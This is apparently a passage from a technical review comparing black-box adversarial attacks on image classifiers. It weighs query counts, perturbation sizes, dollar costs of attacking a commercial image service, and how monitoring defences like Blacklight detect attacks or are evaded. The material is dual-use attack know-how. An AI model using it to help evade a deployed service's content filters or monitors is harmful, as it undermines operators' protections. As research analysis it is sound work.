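The rows use different networks, images and statistics, so they can't be ranked. But the smallest L2 sizes come from attacks that keep shrinking the perturbation after finding an error, and the lowest query counts come mostly from attacks that stop early. Separating the effect of the stopping rule from the effect of the information each attack gets from the classifier requires running the attacks on the same networks.

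### POBA-GA and the Boundary Attack on the same networks

Chen and colleagues compared their genetic attack, POBA-GA, with the Boundary Attack on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 250 from ImageNet resized to 224 × 224 pixels. They report perturbations as "per-pixel L2". This is presumably the measure used in the Boundary Attack paper, the squared L2 size divided by the number of values, because the two papers' ImageNet figures for Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack match to both printed digits on all three networks. The table converts this measure to plain L2.

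| Network | Boundary: success | Queries | L2 | POBA-GA: success | Queries to first error | All queries | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78% | 12,500 | 1.77 | 100% | 94 | 423 | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76% | 12,500 | 0.14 | 100% | 78 | 381 | 0.46 |
| VGG-19 | 72% | 125,000 | 0.23 | 96% | 536 | 3,786 | 1.50 |
| ResNet-50 | 70% | 125,000 | 0.18 | 98% | 492 | 3,614 | 1.45 |
| Inception-v3 | 70% | 125,000 | 0.25 | 95% | 471 | 3,573 | 1.60 |

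The population attack appears to succeed more often than the Boundary Attack with about a thirtieth of the queries, while the Boundary Attack appears to find much smaller perturbations on every dataset except MNIST. However, the success rates and query counts for the Boundary Attack are doubtful.

The query counts are 125,000 on all three ImageNet networks, which is also Foolbox's default maximum, so they look like a preset limit rather than the number of queries the attack needed. POBA-GA's counts are measured averages, well below its maximum of 20,000 on ImageNet (400 rounds of 50 queries).

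The success rates are harder to explain. Chen and colleagues define success as the share of final images with a wrong label, and the Boundary Attack accepts only images with a wrong label, so it could fail only if it found no starting image. They may have applied a distance limit without stating it, or rounded the images before the final check, which can easily move an image right beside the decision boundary back across it. Whatever the reason, the gap between 72% and 96% on VGG-19 isn't evidence that scores or populations make attacks more reliable.

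The perturbation sizes are more informative. POBA-GA's perturbations were smaller than those of most other attacks on MNIST. Chen and colleagues claim the same for CIFAR-10, but there the Boundary Attack and three of the four white-box attacks produced smaller perturbations than POBA-GA. On the ImageNet networks, POBA-GA's perturbations were six to eight times as long as the Boundary Attack's.

Most of that gap comes from stopping early. In the longer run described earlier, with 54,000 queries, POBA-GA's L2 size fell to about 0.35. The drop to a twentieth reported there was in the squared measure. POBA-GA therefore came within about 50% of the Boundary Attack's distance on VGG-19 with less than half as many queries. A fair comparison would give both attacks the same number of queries and record the distance, which Chen and colleagues did not do.

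They also retrained networks on 900 ordinary and 100 adversarial images in each of 20 classes, then attacked the retrained networks. The adversarial images came from five white-box attacks in one version and from POBA-GA in the other.

| Attack on VGG-19 | No adversarial training | Trained on white-box examples | Trained on POBA-GA examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 72% | 52% | 51% |
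| ZOO | 90% | 78% | 74% |
| POBA-GA | 96% | 88% | 34% |

Training on POBA-GA's examples protected the network against POBA-GA, but the Boundary Attack's success rate was almost the same as with the other kind of training. The two attacks may therefore exploit different weaknesses. The first column isn't a proper baseline, because the retrained networks had only 20 classes to tell apart. The doubt about what counts as success for the Boundary Attack also applies to the whole row.

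### What BlackboxBench can and can't compare

Zheng and colleagues tested 29 query attacks, 16 score-based and 13 label-only, under the same rules. The main ImageNet test used 1,000 images, one per class, with a maximum perturbation of 0.03 in L∞ or 3 in L2. Untargeted attacks were limited to 10,000 queries and targeted attacks to 100,000. The target for each image was the class in the middle of the network's ranking, which avoids the easiest and hardest targets. Label-only attacks had to come within the same distance as score-based ones, so success is defined the same way for both.

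BlackboxBench has no genetic, particle-swarm or bee-colony attack. The closest are the attack based on natural evolution strategies, which samples a batch of points but keeps none of them, and the face-recognition attack by Dong and colleagues, which keeps one candidate. The benchmark can therefore show how much an attack gains from using scores, but not from keeping a population.

Its best attacks in both groups borrow gradients from a substitute network. MCG led among score-based attacks, and CISA led among label-only attacks in all four combinations of norm and target. Of the attacks that search at random without a substitute, the strongest were Square Attack with scores and RayS with labels, both of which keep a single candidate. The evidence for this ranking covers mainly L∞, where random search suits the problem.

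When Zheng and colleagues varied the L∞ limit, the natural evolution strategy succeeded on 79% of images at 32 brightness levels out of 255, while every other score-based attack reached 100%. At a limit of one level, Square Attack and MCG tied for the highest rate at 31%, and Parsimonious followed with 27%. The limit alone can change success rates fourfold, so rates from papers with different limits are not comparable, even on the same network.

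Image size has a similar effect. Zheng and colleagues resized ImageNet images to between 32 and 400 pixels a side and found that all the attacks failed more often on small images. A fixed L∞ limit allows less total change when an image has fewer pixel values. With a limit of 0.03, the largest L2 size of a perturbation is 1.7 for a 32 × 32 colour image and 11.6 for a 224 × 224 one. Search-space reduction avoids this disadvantage because it searches over fewer numbers while still changing every pixel of the full-size image.

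In their benchmark, Zheng and colleagues ran most attacks in both norms, including some designed for only one, so an attack may have done poorly because the norm didn't suit it. They also average queries over successful attacks only. To compare how hard different networks are to attack, they divide that average by the success rate, but this ratio gives failures too little weight. In the example from the first section, the ratio would be 2,105 for attack A and 1,333 for attack B, which makes B look better. Yet A needs only a little more than half as many queries per image as B when failures are counted at the full budget. By this ratio, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 were harder to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19 for most methods.

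Label-only attacks also differed so much from one another in the defence tests that any average across them is nearly meaningless. In targeted L∞ attacks with 100,000 queries, RayS and SignFlip succeeded more than 70% of the time against every defence tested. QEBA and two other descendants of HopSkipJump succeeded around 40% of the time, and OPT and Sign-OPT often failed on every image.

### ABCAttack and the Boundary Attack on one architecture

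No paper has directly compared ABCAttack with the Boundary Attack, but Cao et al. and Brendel et al. both attacked the small convolutional networks that Carlini and Wagner designed for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their results can therefore be roughly compared once they are in the same units.

Cao and colleagues report the mean L2 size. Brendel and colleagues report the median of the squared L2 size divided by the number of values. To convert it, multiply by the number of values and take the square root:

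- CIFAR-10: √(5.6 × 10⁻⁶ × 3,072) = √0.0172 ≈ 0.13
- MNIST: √(3.6 × 10⁻³ × 784) = √2.82 ≈ 1.68

The conversion assumes that both papers use the same pixel scale. Cao and colleagues divide brightness by 255 and subtract 0.5, so their values run from −0.5 to 0.5, a range of width 1. Brendel and colleagues describe pixels from 0 to 255 and don't state the scale of their results, but their worked example shows that it also has width 1. The attack in that example starts from uniform random noise, and its first mean squared change is 0.14. The expected mean squared difference between uniform noise and any image lies between 1/12 and 1/3 on a scale of width 1, and between about 5,400 and 21,700 on the 0-to-255 scale.

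Results from other attacks on the same architecture support this reading. The table includes figures for Carlini and Wagner's attack, converted from Brendel and colleagues' results, and for ZOO, taken from Cao and colleagues.

| Untargeted attack | Information | Statistic | MNIST L2 | CIFAR-10 L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Gradient | Median | 1.31 | 0.15 |
| ZOO | Scores | Mean | 1.50 | 0.20 |
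| Boundary Attack | Label | Median | 1.68 | 0.13 |
| ABCAttack, weak starting noise (α = 0.1) | Scores | Mean | 3.35 | 1.24 |
| ABCAttack, main setting (α = 0.5) | Scores | Mean | 4.01 | 1.64 |

ABCAttack's perturbations are about 9 to 13 times as long as the Boundary Attack's on CIFAR-10, and 2.0 to 2.4 times as long on MNIST. The first three attacks receive very different amounts of information, but they end at similar distances because all three minimise L2. ZOO and ABCAttack receive the same scores, but their final perturbations differ greatly in size. So on this architecture, final perturbation size depends mainly on what the attack minimises and when it stops.

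Several things could distort the ratio. One is the choice of statistic, because a few images that need large changes can raise a mean well above the median. Chen and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on the same architecture and reported averages. Their figures convert to root-mean-square L2 distances of 0.14 on CIFAR-10 and 1.77 on MNIST, only slightly above the medians. The mean L2 over those images can't be higher than the root-mean-square, so the choice of statistic can't account for a ninefold gap unless their average leaves out many difficult images.

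The networks share a design but may have been trained separately, and two trained copies can have boundaries at different distances from the same image. Cao and colleagues also attacked the first 1,000 correctly classified test images, whereas Brendel and colleagues say only that they drew 1,000 at random. Their CIFAR-10 sample may therefore include images that the network already got wrong, which need no change. With a network that is about 79% accurate, such images could lower the median noticeably, but probably not by a factor of nine.

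The perturbation sizes differ mainly because the attacks have different stopping rules. ABCAttack stops at the first misclassification it finds within an L∞ distance of 0.05 and doesn't try to shrink the perturbation, whereas the Boundary Attack uses nearly all its queries to shrink it. ABCAttack's mean L2 perturbation of 1.64 is 59% of the largest that its L∞ limit allows (0.05 × √3,072 = 2.77).

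ABCAttack's successful attacks took a mean of 330 queries on CIFAR-10 and 629 on MNIST. Brendel and colleagues give no query totals for these two datasets, but Chen and colleagues list 12,500 for each in their own runs of the Boundary Attack. At that number, the Boundary Attack would use about 38 times as many queries on CIFAR-10 to get a perturbation about a twelfth as long. The trade-off is much worse on MNIST, where it would use 20 times as many queries to shorten the perturbation by a little over half.

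With few queries, the order reverses. In the HopSkipJump paper's tests, the Boundary Attack's median L2 after 1,000 queries was still 2.78 on CIFAR-10 and 6.14 on MNIST, larger than ABCAttack's at its first success. HopSkipJump had reached 0.56 and 2.46 by then. Those tests used other networks, so the numbers are only a guide, but they suggest that the Boundary Attack is behind at that stage because its random walk is slow, rather than because it lacks scores.

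### Three query counts for ZOO

Most population papers express their efficiency as a multiple of ZOO's query count, but they don't agree on what that count is.

| Where the count appears | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAttack paper (targeted, median) | 2,118,222 | 2,064,798 | 2,611,456 |
| ABCAttack paper | 384,000 | 128,000 | 1,280,000 |
| POBA-GA paper | 9,250 | 4,324 | 264,170 |

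The highest MNIST figure is 229 times the lowest. Cao and colleagues list the same 384,000 for targeted and untargeted MNIST attacks, which suggests that the figure was calculated from ZOO's settings rather than measured. The arithmetic supports this, because 384,000 is 3,000 rounds of 128 coordinates and the CIFAR-10 figure, 128,000, is 1,000 rounds. ZOO needs two queries per coordinate and may repeat the whole run nine times, and 128,000 × 2 × 9 is 2,304,000, close to the count in the GenAttack paper.

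The lowest figures probably count queries until ZOO first makes the classifier err. Chen and colleagues report such counts separately for POBA-GA and another attack, and say they do so to help with the comparison to ZOO. At 256 queries per round, 9,250 queries is about 36 rounds, which is plausible for a first success but far too few for ZOO's full schedule.

Each choice of baseline changes the headline. ABCAttack's mean of 629 queries on MNIST is 610 times more efficient than ZOO by the count in its own paper, about 3,400 times by GenAttack's count, and only 15 times by POBA-GA's. None of these numbers says anything new about ABCAttack. (For targeted attacks, Cao and colleagues state a ratio of about 255, but 384,000 divided by their mean of 1,695 is 227.)

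Baselines can also exaggerate differences in perturbation size. Chen and colleagues give ZOO a measure of 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ on CIFAR-10, which converts to an L2 size of 1.33. Cao and colleagues list 0.20 for untargeted ZOO attacks on the same architecture. If Chen and colleagues stopped ZOO early to save queries, that could explain the larger size, but their table would then compare POBA-GA with a version of ZOO that never shrank its perturbations. A safe comparison requires either rerunning the baseline under the new attack's stopping rule or plotting distance against queries for both attacks.

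### What happens when a service withholds its scores

The best test of what scores are worth keeps the attack fixed and removes them. Chen and colleagues' label-only test of POBA-GA, described earlier, did this by estimating scores from 100 noisy copies, and success fell from 98% to 73%. (Their main table gives 96% for the same attack with scores, so a difference of two points means little here.)

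The substitute works poorly because sampling noise can hide small differences between candidates. Suppose the true share of "cat" labels is 0.70 for one candidate and 0.68 for a slightly better one. With 100 copies, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.046, more than twice the difference between them, so the attack will often rank the two in the wrong order. Making the difference twice its own standard error would take about 4,200 copies of each candidate. If an image lies so far from the decision boundary that all 100 copies of every candidate are labelled "cat", the candidates score the same and selection cannot distinguish them.

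A decision-boundary attack works equally well without access to the classifier's scores, because it never uses them. The same is true of a population-based attack whose population starts on the misclassified side of the boundary, as SparseEvo's does.

A service may also return only the top class and its score. This is enough for an untargeted ABCAttack but not for a targeted GenAttack, which needs the target class's score. That score stays hidden until the target becomes the top class, and by then the attack has already succeeded.

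A defence called AAA, included in BlackboxBench, still returns scores but alters them so that score-based attacks update their images in the wrong direction. In Zheng and colleagues' targeted tests, AAA markedly reduced the success rates of score-based attacks, but it has no effect on label-only attacks. Adding random noise to each input mainly raised the number of queries for both kinds of attack, and adversarial training lowered the success rate.

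### What a query costs an attacker

In a laboratory, a query takes almost no time. On CIFAR-10, ABCAttack took an average of 1.4 seconds per attack on a desktop computer, or about 4 milliseconds per query. Querying a remote service adds a charge, a delay and some risk.

At $1.50 per thousand queries, the price quoted earlier for Google's image service, the charge is small for most of these attacks:

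| Attack on one ImageNet image | Queries | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, short run | 1,000 | $1.50 |
| POBA-GA, VGG-19 | 3,786 | $5.68 |
| ABCAttack, Inception-v3, failures included | 5,483 | $8.22 |
| Boundary Attack, Chen and colleagues' budget | 125,000 | $187.50 |
| Boundary Attack to convergence, ResNet-50 | 1,200,000 | $1,800.00 |

The ABCAttack row includes failed attacks because a service charges for their queries too. How long an attack takes depends on how many queries the attacker can submit at once. If each answer takes a tenth of a second and queries are sent one at a time, 1.2 million queries take 33 hours. A genetic algorithm can submit a whole generation at once, and HopSkipJump can submit its random directions at once, but each step of the Boundary Attack depends on the previous answer.

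Researchers who attack real services usually set low query limits. Chen and colleagues allowed POBA-GA 1,000 queries on Google's cloud platform, in 50 generations of 20 queries each. For the one image they show, the service's confidence in "egg", apparently the wrong label, rose from 64% to 83% over the run. They report no success rate, so the example shows only that the attack can work on that platform.

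### Queries that raise an alarm

Counting all queries equally ignores the added risk to the attacker when the original label alerts the system's operator, as with the filter for prohibited images described earlier. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the Boundary Attack received that label on 3,843 of its queries, or 84%.

They measured only label-only attacks, but for a score-based attack such as ABCAttack, the share of queries that trigger alarms follows from the stopping rule. An untargeted attack that stops at the first misclassification receives the original label, and so triggers an alarm, on every query before the last. On Inception-v3, a successful ABCAttack run therefore triggers an average of 2,758 alarms in 2,759 queries, and a failed run triggers 30,000. Including failures, the average is about 5,480 alarms per image, compared with 3,843 for the Boundary Attack. These totals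 are only roughly comparable because the networks and permitted distances differ, but the shares are not in doubt.

A population attack that continues after its first error can have a lower share of queries that return the original label, because its later candidates are often misclassified. On average, POBA-GA on VGG-19 found its first error after 536 of its 3,786 queries, but it isn't known how many of the remaining queries returned the original label. A boundary method has an advantage on this measure that ordinary query counts don't show, since it starts from a misclassified input and crosses the decision boundary only to locate it.

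Blacklight, the monitoring defence mentioned earlier, looks for the many near-copies of the same picture that a query attack submits, so it doesn't need a prohibited class. Ordinary users seldom submit such copies. Blacklight rounds the pixel values of each incoming image, computes short codes (hashes) from overlapping segments and stores a small selection of them as a fingerprint. If a new image shares enough codes with an earlier one, Blacklight flags it and the service can refuse to answer. Because of the rounding, small changes usually leave many of the codes intact.

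Both families produce such near-copies, though at different stages of the attack. ABCAttack keeps every value of its candidates within 0.05 of the original, so even in the first round no two candidates can differ by more than 0.10 in any value. The Boundary Attack starts from noise or another picture, so its first queries may look nothing like the original. However, each step changes the current image only slightly, and successive queries closely resemble each other.

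The Blacklight paper reports that its defense detected all eight query attacks it was tested on, some score-based and some label-only, often after only a handful of queries. With detection that early, the difference between 330 queries and 12,500 would hardly matter, because neither attack would finish. DPAttack reportedly evaded Blacklight altogether. Later research has also found that attackers who adapt to this kind of monitoring can often evade it, so high detection rates against standard attacks don't guarantee protection.
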